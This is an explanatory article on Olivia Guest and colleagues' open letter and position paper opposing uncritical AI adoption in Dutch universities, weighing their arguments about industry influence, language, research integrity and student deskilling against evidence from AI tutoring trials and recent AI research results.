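# Olivia Guest and colleagues against the uncritical adoption of AI in academia

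## The open letter and the position paper

In June 2025 a group of academics in the Netherlands asked their universities in an open letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, to stop adopting AI products uncritically. They addressed it to the country's universities, its universities of applied sciences (which offer more vocational degrees) and the executive boards, the small appointed bodies that run Dutch universities. Eighteen academics, fifteen of whom had launched the letter, then gave their reasons at length in a position paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia*. The paper, whose lead author is Olivia Guest of Radboud University in Nijmegen, draws on other people's research for its evidence.

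The products in question are mainly chatbots such as ChatGPT and similar functions that Microsoft and other companies now build into office software. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. Systems that produce text, images or code are commonly called generative AI. Guest and the other authors think the phrase obscures more than it explains, and they put quotation marks around "AI" in the paper's title.

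Guest and colleagues use "uncritical adoption" to mean taking up or imposing AI products without scrutiny of the sellers' claims, without debate and without a real option to refuse. Their standard example is a software update that adds a chatbot. Leiden University's announcement (2026) of a seminar that co-author Andrea Reyes Elizondo gave on the paper summarizes the complaint that academics, students and support staff had no say, and that their employers now expect them to work AI into teaching and research.

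### The authors

Guest and Iris van Rooij, whose name is second on the letter and last on the paper, are computational cognitive scientists, who study the mind by building formal and computer models of it. Guest is an assistant professor and van Rooij is a professor in Radboud's department of cognitive science and artificial intelligence. The programme for the 2025 course *Summer School Critical AI Literacy* lists van Rooij as the department's head.

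Five of the paper's eighteen authors listed that department as their affiliation when they launched the letter, and two more, Marcela Suarez and Ileana Camerino, taught in Radboud's School of Artificial Intelligence. In Amsterdam, Ronald de Haan works on theoretical computer science and Felienne Hermans on computer science education. Dagmar Monett is a professor of computer science in Berlin. The others come from economics, pedagogy, science education and the history of books.

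This matters because people who object to a new technology in the classroom can expect to be told that they don't understand it, which is hard to say to people who teach the subject. Their background also explains a complaint that might otherwise seem pedantic, that companies use "artificial intelligence", the name of a field of study, as the name of a product line. Their expertise supports some of their claims better than others. Knowing how a language model works helps in judging what its sellers say it can do, but finding out whether students who use one learn less requires experiments on students.

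### From letter to journal article

The letter is dated 27 June 2025, the last day of that first summer school on AI at Radboud, which van Rooij, Suarez and Barbara Müller had organised with a colleague. It had 31 initial signatories. Fifteen worked at Radboud, and the rest at seven other universities and two universities of applied sciences.

On 8 July the organisers emailed the letter to Radboud's executive board, which had not replied a year later. The organisers also asked signatories elsewhere in Dutch higher education to send it to their own employers. The newspaper *Trouw* reported on the letter.

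The position paper came out as a preprint, a version posted before journal publication, on 5 September, according to *70 years of AI hype* (2025), a blog post from the following week. The organisers announced the paper on the letter's page the day after it came out. Radboud University's communications staff wrote about it that month in *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, where van Rooij says that AI often enters classrooms and research "without proper debate or consent".

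The journal *Digital Culture & Education* published the paper on 8 May 2026 (volume 16, issue 2, pages 85–118). Guest and colleagues describe their changes to the text as minor, but they wrote a new abstract with a different emphasis. The first abstract, which the research blog beSpacific reprinted, begins with tobacco, combustion engines and social media, products that societies took up "under the banner of progress" and came to regret. They then object that Microsoft Office comes with chatbots, that nobody at the universities had a say in this, and that rejecting AI "is not considered a valid position".

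Guest and colleagues begin the 2026 abstract with the AI companies and their rhetoric. They write that phrases like "generative AI" exist to dazzle and to avoid scrutiny. They then list ideas they want colleagues to be able to reject, including that universities must embrace the future, that the present wave of hype is unlike earlier ones, and that all students now cheat or need AI. This version no longer mentions the open letter, but it shares the preprint's two aims of countering the industry's marketing and safeguarding higher education and scientific integrity. The journal abstract also makes it clearer that Guest and colleagues dispute what the companies say about the technology. Someone who knows only the preprint's abstract could think the paper was a protest only about process.

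### The five demands

The letter's first demand is that universities resist the introduction of AI into their own software systems, "from Microsoft to OpenAI to Apple". The signatories do not want university data to train models that they consider useless to them and harmful. In practice, the people who buy and configure the software would have to switch functions off or find another supplier.

The next demand, a ban on AI for student assignments, has drawn the most argument. The signatories want universities to treat AI use as they treat essay mills, which sell students finished coursework. They argue that it leads to deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would have trained it. How far research on learning supports this argument is contested.

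The signatories also ask universities to stop normalising hype. They write that the products "do not have the advertised capacities" and that adopting them puts students and staff at risk of breaking legal and scholarly standards. The claim about capacities concerns AI as it stood in June 2025, so later progress in the technology is more likely to undermine it than any other part of the letter. The risk of breaking standards would remain even with a very capable system if its use broke the rules on privacy or on crediting sources.

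A fourth demand is that staff have the academic freedom to enforce these principles in their classrooms, in their research and on the computers their employers require them to use.

Finally, the signatories want universities to sustain critical thinking about AI and keep scholarly discussion free of conflicts of interest from industry funding. They add that reasoned resistance "must always be an option."

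In the letter's opening paragraph, the signatories make a further request that is not on the list. They call for "reconsidering any direct financial relationships between Dutch universities and AI companies". This is milder than the ban on AI in assignments, since a university could reconsider a contract and keep it. The request stems from a worry about industry capture, in which companies' money, products and language shape what universities study, teach and say. The signatories' precedent is the tobacco industry. Guest points out in Radboud University's news item that tobacco companies long cited university research they had paid for as proof that their products were healthy.

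### How an objection to "uncritical" adoption includes a ban

The word "uncritical" in both titles suggests an objection to how universities adopt AI. A ban on AI in assignments, however, rules out that use even if a university adopts AI carefully. Much of the later dispute is about how the ban relates to the objection.

Replication Index's *Against the “Against”*, a blog post from October 2025, mainly argues that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical adoption and so leave no room for critical use. Cognitive Bleed's *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation*, a newsletter essay by a teacher of academic writing, observes that nobody defends uncritical adoption. It argues that the natural opposite is critical adoption, with clear limits and a clear purpose, but that Guest and colleagues call for abstinence instead. If that is right, nearly everyone would agree with their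 title, but many of those people would oppose what the text asks for.

Guest and colleagues have a decent answer, which is that criticism can end in rejection. A university that examines a product, finds that it harms students and forbids it for coursework has acted critically, and nobody thinks the ban on essay mills should be replaced with a policy of using them critically. On this view, the uncritical people are those who treat adoption as settled and debate only its terms, which is the complaint in the first abstract. Guest and colleagues are also open about their conclusion. Cognitive Bleed quotes the preprint's closing comparison with smoking, in which people both quit individually and demand regulation of the tobacco industry.

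So the title and the ban are consistent if the ban is read as a conclusion the authors have already reached. But the letter doesn't describe any use of a chatbot that the signatories would accept, so readers can't tell whether the signatories are setting conditions or refusing outright. The demand for academic freedom has a related problem. A general ban would stop a lecturer who has examined the evidence carefully and decided that students should use a chatbot for one assignment and critique its answer. The letter's wording wouldn't protect that lecturer, because the signatories ask only for the freedom "to enforce these principles".

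*Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), a counter-letter posted on the same site on 12 July, repeats word for word the demands on academic freedom and on independence from industry funding. It drops the other three and adds new ones, including protection for disabled students who depend on tools such as text-to-speech. It also disputes the claim about deskilling by citing cognitive offloading, the practice of handing part of a mental task to an outside aid such as notes, a calculator or a chatbot. Taking notes, for example, frees attention for other things. The counter-letter had a single signature in November 2025, so it is not evidence of how widely people hold this view. It does show that someone can want universities to be independent of AI companies and still oppose the ban.

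### What the signatures show

On 25 May 2026 the original letter's page listed 1,827 signatures, with 1,701 listed as verified. By mid-November it listed 2,078, with 1,919 listed as verified. About 250 new signatures in six months is a respectable rate for a petition well over a year old, and it suggests that the letter still circulates.

The number of signatures cannot show what share of Dutch academics agree with the letter. The signers include students, a lawyer, a Buddhist monk in Sydney and an office worker at Thailand's electricity authority. Of the first 60 people on the list, 18 gave a workplace or home outside the Netherlands, and some verified signatures are anonymous. Nobody knows how many people read the letter and declined to sign. Each signature covers the whole text, so a lecturer who wants the chatbot out of Microsoft Word but has doubts about the ban counts the same as one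 who wants both. The 31 people who put their names and posts to the letter at the start are better evidence of support within the profession than the two thousand who followed. They show that this support spans disciplines, but not how large it is.

### Other letters and the courses

A German version of the letter appeared in November 2025, and in December the organisers asked their readers to sign another open letter, "Thoughtfully Shaping Our Digital Future".

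They also publicised a letter to the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said in May 2025 that AI was expected to approach human reasoning in 2026. On 10 November, 73 scientists asked the Commission to retract the statement, in a letter published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that they also wanted the Commission to evaluate companies' marketing claims and seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatories, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). It makes the same complaint about hype as the Dutch letter, but to a government instead of a university board.

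Guest and colleagues call this teaching critical AI literacy, by which they mean the knowledge a person needs to judge claims about AI and, where warranted, to refuse its use. Guest's web page *Critical AI* sets the standard at an "expert-level critical perspective", enough to tell hype from genuine claims in theoretical computer science. The phrase is older than their campaign. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024), a paper on metaphors for ChatGPT, takes it from a 2023 text by Bali and treats it as a means of helping students use AI tools sceptically. Calls for critical AI literacy can therefore refer to quite different kinds of teaching.

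At Radboud, the name "critical AI literacy" covers a research project, courses in the School of Artificial Intelligence and a symposium, whose recorded talks went online in October 2025. Radboud University's project page, *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)*, says the aim is to help people find ways of "resisting or reclaiming AI" in their own work. The summer schools also moved toward this aim. The 2025 course was for present and future policymakers and users of AI, and was meant to help them make informed decisions about integrating AI into their sustainability strategies. Suarez, Guest and van Rooij then offered a five-day course for June 2026 on critical AI literacies "for Resisting and Reclaiming". In *Summer School*, van Rooij (2026) announced that it was open to people with no prior knowledge. Radboud Summer School set the fee at €925 and the maximum at 30 participants, and required only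 an interest in the subject and a willingness to carry out a group project on resisting AI hype.

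## The case on industry influence, language and scholarly integrity

Guest and colleagues base their demands on arguments about language, money and the rules of research. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the rest. They also make a claim about what AI can do. Results from 2026 have made that claim outdated, so it matters how much of their case depends on it.

### Vague words

Put in steps, the argument about language is this:

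1. To judge a product, people need to know what it is and what it does.
2. "Artificial intelligence" and "generative AI" don't tell them, since "AI" can mean anything from a field of study to a piece of software.
3. The words do suggest that the product thinks, which helps whoever sells it.
4. So academics who repeat the words make the product harder to scrutinise and do some of the seller's advertising.

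The second step is easy to defend. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that general definitions of AI tend to fail because they depend on human intelligence, which is badly defined, or on a vague likeness to people. It is unclear, for example, whether a system counts as AI once it can do one thing that only people could do before, or only when it can do everything they can. In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, Guest (2025) proposes treating AI as a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to do some human mental work. Guest's examples include the abacus and the alarm clock. This definition makes AI sound less glamorous, but it is too broad to help a university decide which functions to switch off in Microsoft Office.

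The third step has independent support. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe "glosslighting", in which a speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, the audience hears the everyday meaning, and the speaker can retreat to the technical one when challenged. One of their examples is a well-known paper on getting language models to write out intermediate steps before an answer. The paper has "Elicits Reasoning" in its title but leaves open whether the model is "actually" reasoning. "Hallucination" similarly suggests a mind that misperceives, whereas a model that prints a made-up reference has produced a statistically likely string of words.

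Guest and colleagues claim in their journal abstract that phrases such as "generative AI" dazzle "by design". LaCroix and colleagues make a weaker claim, which requires only that the misleading effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward it, not that anyone intends to deceive. The weaker claim is better supported. There is some evidence of design for the older term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy coined in 1955 partly to attract attention and money for a summer workshop.

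The argument also creates a difficulty for the open letter, whose signatories want universities to ban "AI" in student assignments. They don't say whether that covers a grammar checker or a program that reads text aloud to a blind student. To enforce a ban, a university would need the precise list of products and functions that Guest and colleagues want sellers to provide.

### The assumptions they reject

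Guest and colleagues also object to several "frames", assumptions that settle a debate before it starts. One is that universities must embrace the future, which treats AI as inevitable and leaves only how to adapt to it open for discussion. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, disputes that inevitability in a Carnegie Council podcast, arguing that technology reflects people's decisions about what to build. Her argument holds for a university's own software, but a university has much less say over the phones its students carry or the jobs they will apply for, so it has to adapt to some extent even if it buys no AI.

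Guest and colleagues also dispute the claim that the present wave of hype is unlike earlier ones. They quote old predictions and complaints, several of which *70 years of AI hype* reprints. In 1955, McCarthy and three colleagues expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Thirty years later, Tom Athanasiou complained that the culture of AI "thrives on exaggeration and refuses to examine its own failures". An essay from Harvard's Ash Center adds the example of Watson, which IBM sold for use in health care. Some critics called it a mismatch for that work, and others called it dangerous. This record is a good reason to discount forecasts from people with something to sell, but it is weak evidence about what a given product does now. Machines today do use language and solve problems once reserved for humans,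 as the 1955 group hoped, though this took about seventy years.

On her web page, Guest traces the idea that human-like systems are "a sensible or possible goal" to two errors, anthropomorphism and circular reasoning. The circular reasoning might go as follows. A company trains a program on human writing and tunes it to sound like a person. People then notice that it sounds like a person and conclude that something person-like is going on inside. But the company built that resemblance, so it isn't independent evidence of a mind. This is a sound objection to inferring understanding from fluent text, but it has no bearing on whether the text is correct, which people can check without any view about minds.

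Van Rooij, Guest and four colleagues tried to go further in 2024 with a formal proof that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning roughly that the work grows too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic computer. Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof lets the data follow almost any pattern, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. The same reasoning would show that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although they can. Guerzhoy does not claim to show that human-like AI is feasible, but the objection is serious, and the theorem as it stands gives universities no reason to expect a limit on what AI products will do.

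### Tobacco money and AI money

The argument about industry relies on a historical comparison:

1. Tobacco companies paid for university research, and their money distorted what people believed about smoking.
2. AI companies pay for much of the research on AI and also supply tools that universities use.
3. Their money can distort research in the same way.
4. So universities should keep AI companies at a distance.

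*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) sets out the history behind the first step. In 1954 American tobacco companies ran a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who safeguard public health. They set up a council to fund independent scientists. In 1986 the council boasted of spending over $130 million on research that had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money funded research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, and sought out projects that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had taken the council's grants.

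In Guest's short version, the companies cited this research as proof that their products were healthy. Guest leaves out Abdalla and Abdalla's concession that much of the research was good. The companies gained by choosing which questions to fund and by advertising their generosity. So industry money can distort a field even if no researcher fakes a result, and peer review of individual papers won't catch it.

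Most of the documented evidence of industry influence on AI research concerns financial ties. Abdalla and Abdalla found that NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had at least two large technology companies among its top-tier sponsors every year from 2015, and more than five in the last years they examined. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had at least one organiser with a current or recent post at such a company, and the exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Google sponsored FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, in each of its first three years. There is also some evidence of direct pressure, since leaked documents show that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone".

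These figures predate ChatGPT, and they show conflicts of interest but not how far those conflicts changed anyone's findings. Showing that would require comparing funded and unfunded studies of the same question. Van Rooij is careful to speak only of a "risk of distorting scientific knowledge" in Radboud University's news item. LaCroix and colleagues presented their attack on the industry's language at FAccT, and one of them works for the AI company Hugging Face. Sponsorship clearly doesn't silence everyone, though the tobacco council also funded good work.

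The cases differ in other ways. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits made their files public. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such files for technology companies and make no claim about intent. They call the analogy imperfect and admit that they chose it partly because tobacco funding disgusts people, which is a reason for readers to be wary of it. The public strategies also differ. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that tobacco companies cast doubt on harms that scientists had already found, while AI companies fill the debate with possible future risks.

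The biggest difference between AI and tobacco is that AI is useful for research, so universities that refuse it give up a useful tool, which they didn't do when they refused tobacco money. AI companies can also influence universities in a way tobacco companies couldn't, by supplying research tools as well as funding. The journal abstract mentions petroleum alongside tobacco, and petroleum is the better comparison because people depended on it while its makers shaped the debate about its harms.

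If the analogy holds even partly, it supports stronger action than the open letter's signatories request. They ask universities only to reconsider their direct financial ties. Abdalla and Abdalla think that disclosing a conflict of interest only signals that a problem exists, and they favour ending or severely curtailing the relationship.

### A literature review with a chatbot

The argument about integrity starts from rules that Dutch researchers already have to follow:

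1. The Dutch research code requires honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility.
2. Most current AI products make it hard or impossible to meet those requirements.
3. So researchers shouldn't use the products unless they can show that a particular use meets them.

Radboud University's *Generative AI and research integrity* (2025) takes a similar position. Mark Dingemanse first wrote these guidelines in April 2024, with feedback from Guest and van Rooij, among others. Guest and van Rooij go further elsewhere, writing, "Ultimately, contemporary AI is research misconduct". Replication Index's *Is Using AI in Science Really “Research Misconduct”?* (2025) quotes and disputes this claim.

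Suppose a researcher who studies sleep and memory asks a company's chatbot to find the relevant papers, summarise them and draft a literature review.

On honesty, Guest and colleagues require that nobody use AI secretly. The researcher can meet this requirement by disclosing what the chatbot did. Hosseini and colleagues used to favour mandatory disclosure too, but they changed their minds in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025), partly because they think machines now deserve less credit for help with writing. But in this case the chatbot also chose what to read, and readers of a review would want to know that.

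Scrupulousness takes more work. The position paper allows only products that are well specified and have been validated for the scientific use in question. Without that validation, the researcher has to compare every cited paper with the chatbot's summary. This catches invented references and misreadings, but finding relevant studies that the chatbot left out takes an independent search. With both checks, the chatbot saves much less time.

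The example fails most clearly on transparency. Guest and colleagues want AI in research to be open source and reproducible, and a proprietary chatbot is not open source. The company can also change the model without notice, so a colleague who enters the same request next year may get a different review. Recording prompts, versions and dates, as Dingemanse advises, helps only a little. A defender could fairly answer that nobody can rerun a scholar's private reading for an essay-like review either. But researchers who write systematic reviews publish their search procedure so that others can repeat it, and a chatbot whose workings are secret doesn't allow that.

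The risk to a scholar's independence depends on the subject, since a chatbot company has a large stake in a review of whether chatbots help students but little interest in sleep research. Radboud University's guidelines also warn that such products excel at producing the most plausible "average" view of a topic, which could make even a review of sleep research more conventional than if its author had written it alone.

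The University of Montpellier's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Academic Research* says human authors are responsible for their text, however much of it AI drafted, and a careful researcher can accept that responsibility. But Guest and colleagues' concerns also include harm to people and the environment, and breaches of copyright, privacy and labour law. An individual user can avoid uploading confidential data but has no control over how the company trained the model.

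So the researcher could meet some of the principles with effort, but would fail the strict version of transparency whatever they did. An open model running on the university's own computers would remove much of that problem, and Dingemanse recommends this to anyone who does use AI. The guidelines also list limited uses that may be acceptable, such as correcting scanning errors in historical documents. The argument is therefore strong against proprietary products and against handing over a whole review, but much weaker against small uses that the author discloses. Misconduct is too strong a word for Replication Index's example, in which an academic who is not a native speaker of English has a chatbot polish the prose so that reviewers judge the ideas instead of the fluency.

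### Downes's objections

The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2025) dismissed the paper within days. He couldn't think of anything that academics adopt uncritically, and he called AI the most criticised technology he had seen in his years in the field. Guest and colleagues write that values such as sustainability, openness and inclusion "should naturally constrain AI use". Downes thought they should defend those values explicitly instead of attacking AI. In December he made a similar complaint about a later paper by three of them, which he said was "addressing the symptoms rather than the problem".

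He is right that there is a lot of criticism. The editorial *Critiquing AI in Education* notes that critical approaches have become common in its own journal, *Postdigital Science and Education*. But Guest and colleagues use "uncritical" to describe how institutions adopt AI. A university can buy a chatbot for everyone on campus while its academics publish critiques of AI, since the people making the purchase don't have to read them.

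Guest and colleagues have a partial answer to the criticism of their choice of target. Their integrity argument starts with values and applies them to products, and it's hard to see how else a value could affect a purchase. In *Towards Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacies*, which Downes criticised in December, Guest, Suarez and van Rooij (2025) insist that shared values must guide universities and that AI cannot be allowed to drive change, "even positive change". If they mean that companies shouldn't set the agenda, this follows from what they say about values. Read literally, it would require a university to reject an improvement because of where it came from. That would put the objection to AI ahead of the values, which is roughly what Downes suspected.

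### Can AI do academic work?

In a Radboud University news item from September 2025, the researchers state that AI "is not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work". This is no longer true. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. The model got 49 of the final answers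 right and found errors in some of the human solutions.

A defender of the claim could point out that the physics problems were well defined and that Alpöge guided the mathematics, at least until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Neither result shows that AI can write a good ethnography or a fair review of a messy literature. But the claim was a general one, and proving the Riemann Hypothesis is clearly academic work. Guest and colleagues' own principle of honesty forbids unfounded claims about what AI can do, and that ought to include claims that understate its abilities.

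The same technology also produces a lot of bad work. In *AI slop and the destruction of knowledge* (LLRX, 2025), van Rooij argues that the AI-generated definitions on ScienceDirect, the publisher Elsevier's research platform, harm science and asks for their removal. Guest's web page links to a *Rolling Stone* report that real journals are citing papers that AI invented. These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Volume is better documented. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Such papers are not necessarily false, but they add to moderators' work.

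These facts are compatible because some work is easier to check than other work. A computer can verify a proof in Lean, and the physicists had answers to compare with. Nobody has an equally easy way to detect a fabricated reference in a long bibliography or a paper that adds almost nothing. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it also makes it easier to produce more papers than reviewers can read.

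Much of Guest and colleagues' case holds without their claim about what AI can do. The argument from industry money gets stronger, since universities will depend more on a supplier whose product works. Transparency, independence and responsibility don't depend on error rates, so even if a proprietary chatbot never made a mistake, its workings would still be secret and it would still belong to a company with its own interests. However, a product that passed a proper validation would meet their standard of scrupulousness. The argument about language also loses some force. "Reasoning" may still mislead people about how a model works, but impressive terms pose less risk to buyers when the product performs well.

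One further argument does not depend on AI performing badly. "You simply can't automate science", van Rooij says in another Radboud University news item. That looks doubtful now as a prediction about results, but it can also be a point about what science is for. Trotta (2025) makes this point more clearly in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*. He thinks AI offers much promise, but wants to restrain its use in research because the primary aim of academia is to advance knowledge for humans. The Riemann proof illustrates the concern. It first appeared as 17 million lines of code, too many for anyone to read through. A version of 76,000 lines followed within days and also passed a computer check, as Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true,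 but learning why will take them longer. They may well use AI for that too, which is consistent with Trotta's argument as long as people end up understanding the answer.

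## Deskilling, and whether to ban AI or teach its use

The open letter says that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning and deskill critical thought". This is the easiest of its claims to test, because researchers can give some students a chatbot and compare their exam results with those of other students. The experiments so far suggest that students learn less when a chatbot does their work. They also suggest that a well-designed AI tutor can help students learn, which weakens the case for a general ban.

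### How automation could weaken thinking

A lecturer sets an essay on the causes of the First World War so that students practise finding sources, deciding which to believe and putting an argument in order. If a chatbot writes the essay, the student misses that practice, even though the lecturer receives much the same document. The signatories say that academic training exists to develop skills for problems nobody has solved before, so finishing quickly doesn't matter.

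In Radboud University's news item, Guest also says that students who learn through automation, without learning how and why things work, "won't be able to solve problems when something actually breaks". Suppose a student has a chatbot run all their statistics, and it treats postcodes as quantities and averages them. Someone who has analysed data by hand would probably notice the mistake, but this student might copy out the result. The letter's reading list includes Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic account of this problem in industry, where machines take over the routine work and operators lose the practice they need for when the machines fail.

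Guest expects breakdowns "often, based on the AI output we now see". That prediction is less plausible now that models have become much more reliable. But the argument does not depend on frequent errors, because rare ones are harder to spot and a person who seldom has to correct a machine gets little practice at it. The argument would fail if nobody needed to check the output. It would also fail if students could learn to check it without first doing the work themselves, which is roughly what most of the critics believe.

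### What students want

The signatories accuse companies of trying to get products into classrooms by falsely claiming that students are lazy or can't write. In the news item, Guest says "study after study" shows that students want to think critically, and that large numbers of them would favour banning ChatGPT and similar tools.

She doesn't name the studies there, and surveys support some of her claims better than others. Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University asked students who use AI in their degree what they would do if told not to use it in an assessment. According to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, 67% said they would not use it, though that doesn't necessarily mean they want a ban. Only 5.2% of habitual users admitted to using it always or most of the time when they knew they weren't allowed to. People tend to underreport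 cheating, so the true figure is probably higher.

Kapoor, a writer at UC Berkeley, interviewed a researcher about a large survey of undergraduates at selective American universities, which found that misuse rises as students use AI more often. The researcher attributes this to competition for near-perfect grades, the cost of a longer degree, and how easy the tools make it to avoid a night's work, rather than to laziness.

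The best support for Guest comes from British schools. In research for Oxford University Press, 80% of pupils aged 13 to 18 said they regularly used AI for schoolwork, yet 62% said it had harmed their skills and development. The *Guardian* reported these figures in *Pupils fear AI is eroding their ability to study, research finds*, which the blog zoozethehorse (2025) reposted. A ban could help any pupils who wish nobody used AI but keep using it because giving it up alone would mean spending longer on homework than everyone else.

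A blog post on the University of Groningen's site, however, reports that a sizeable portion of students pushed strongly to let AI replace skills such as writing essays. Guest is probably right that most students aren't lazy, but her claim that large numbers would back a ban needs better evidence.

### Chatbots that give the answers

The letter's reading list includes Gerlich's survey *AI tools in society* (2025), which found that people who used AI more tended to think less critically. The survey is correlational, so it doesn't justify the words "has been shown" and can't establish whether AI weakens people's thinking or people who dislike thinking hard use more AI.

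Bastani and colleagues (2025) produced stronger evidence with a field experiment in a Turkish high school. Some students practised mathematics with plain GPT-4, a leading chatbot model at the time. Others used a version restricted to tutor-like guidance, and a control group had no AI. Hendrick reports in *The Death of the University Degree* that students with plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the control group on practice problems, but 17% lower on exams without it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) point out in *One Click Away* that the harm disappeared with the restricted version.

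This fits the signatories' argument well. It also suggests why students might not notice a problem, since their practice was going better than before. But the subjects were schoolchildren, and the outcome depended on how the researchers had set up the chatbot.

Hendrick also describes an experiment by Barcaui in which some undergraduates studied with ChatGPT and others by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the traditional group 68.5%. The gap remained after adjustment for study time. Among the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring a lasting effect on university students, but it tested memory, and the signatories are more worried about writing and reasoning.

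### AI tutors

AI tutors designed for teaching have mostly done better. Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller tested one on 194 students in a Harvard physics course, as Harvard University (2024) reports. They wrote instructions for each lesson so that the tutor would behave like an experienced teacher. Each student took one lesson with the tutor and another in a class built around active group work. Students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, but they were tested immediately afterwards, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered later.

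Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. Some had only the textbook, and others also had an AI tutor. The tutor improved learning, and students who had it didn't cut back on their reading.

The school trials of 2026 were larger. In Sierra Leone, Google and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms, with 1,763 students, to use the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini or to carry on as usual. Google asked teachers to use the tool in half of the lessons they led over eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google's *Teaching with Gemini*. That would move an average student past about 10% of their classmates. Google was testing its own product, which is the kind of conflict of interest Guest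 and colleagues warn about, although it registered the trial in advance.

Oreopoulos and Low had independent funding and found a much smaller effect. Over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo gives hints and withholds answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without AI, based on other research. Almost every student tried the tutor, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Mainly because the students used Khanmigo so little, it doesn't seem to have deskilled them.

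Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found larger gains among university students. In 55 classes with 7,200 students, each instructor designed an AI tool for their own course. Classes chosen at random used the tools immediately, while the rest waited a term. The researchers measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams and excluded any exam that allowed AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations counted by student and 0.26 counted by class.

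This is the best evidence about universities so far, because it covers whole terms and tests what students can do alone. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59 for the larger figure, and the courses were nearly all in applied science, technology and mathematics. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other major studies found that AI harmed learning. They credit their better result to the instructors' freedom, but they can't establish that without a comparison group that used a centrally designed tool. Students in the waiting classes could presumably also use ChatGPT on their own. If so, the trial compared a good AI tool with whatever students were already doing, and it doesn't show what would happen if students stopped using AI for assignments.

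Evidence on AI's effects in schools remains thin. A Stanford review, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counted 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in its March edition, which drew on a collection of more than 800. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, for Education Week, that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In the March edition, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found clear gains while students could use AI and mixed results once they no longer could.

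None of the trials described here followed students through a degree or tested a ban on AI in take-home work. A university would most want studies of these kinds before adopting the signatories' demand.

### Whether students need practice without AI

Some critics of the ban doubt that unaided practice matters so much, some think it would fail, and some object to a university making the choice for everyone.

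The counter-letter, *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, makes the first argument. It defends cognitive offloading, such as taking notes, and accuses the signatories of misunderstanding how working memory functions. The Times Higher Education opinion piece *Invoking AI’s harm to critical thinking is a weak defence for universities* makes a similar case, mocking the idea that earlier generations should have resisted the printing press and the calculator.

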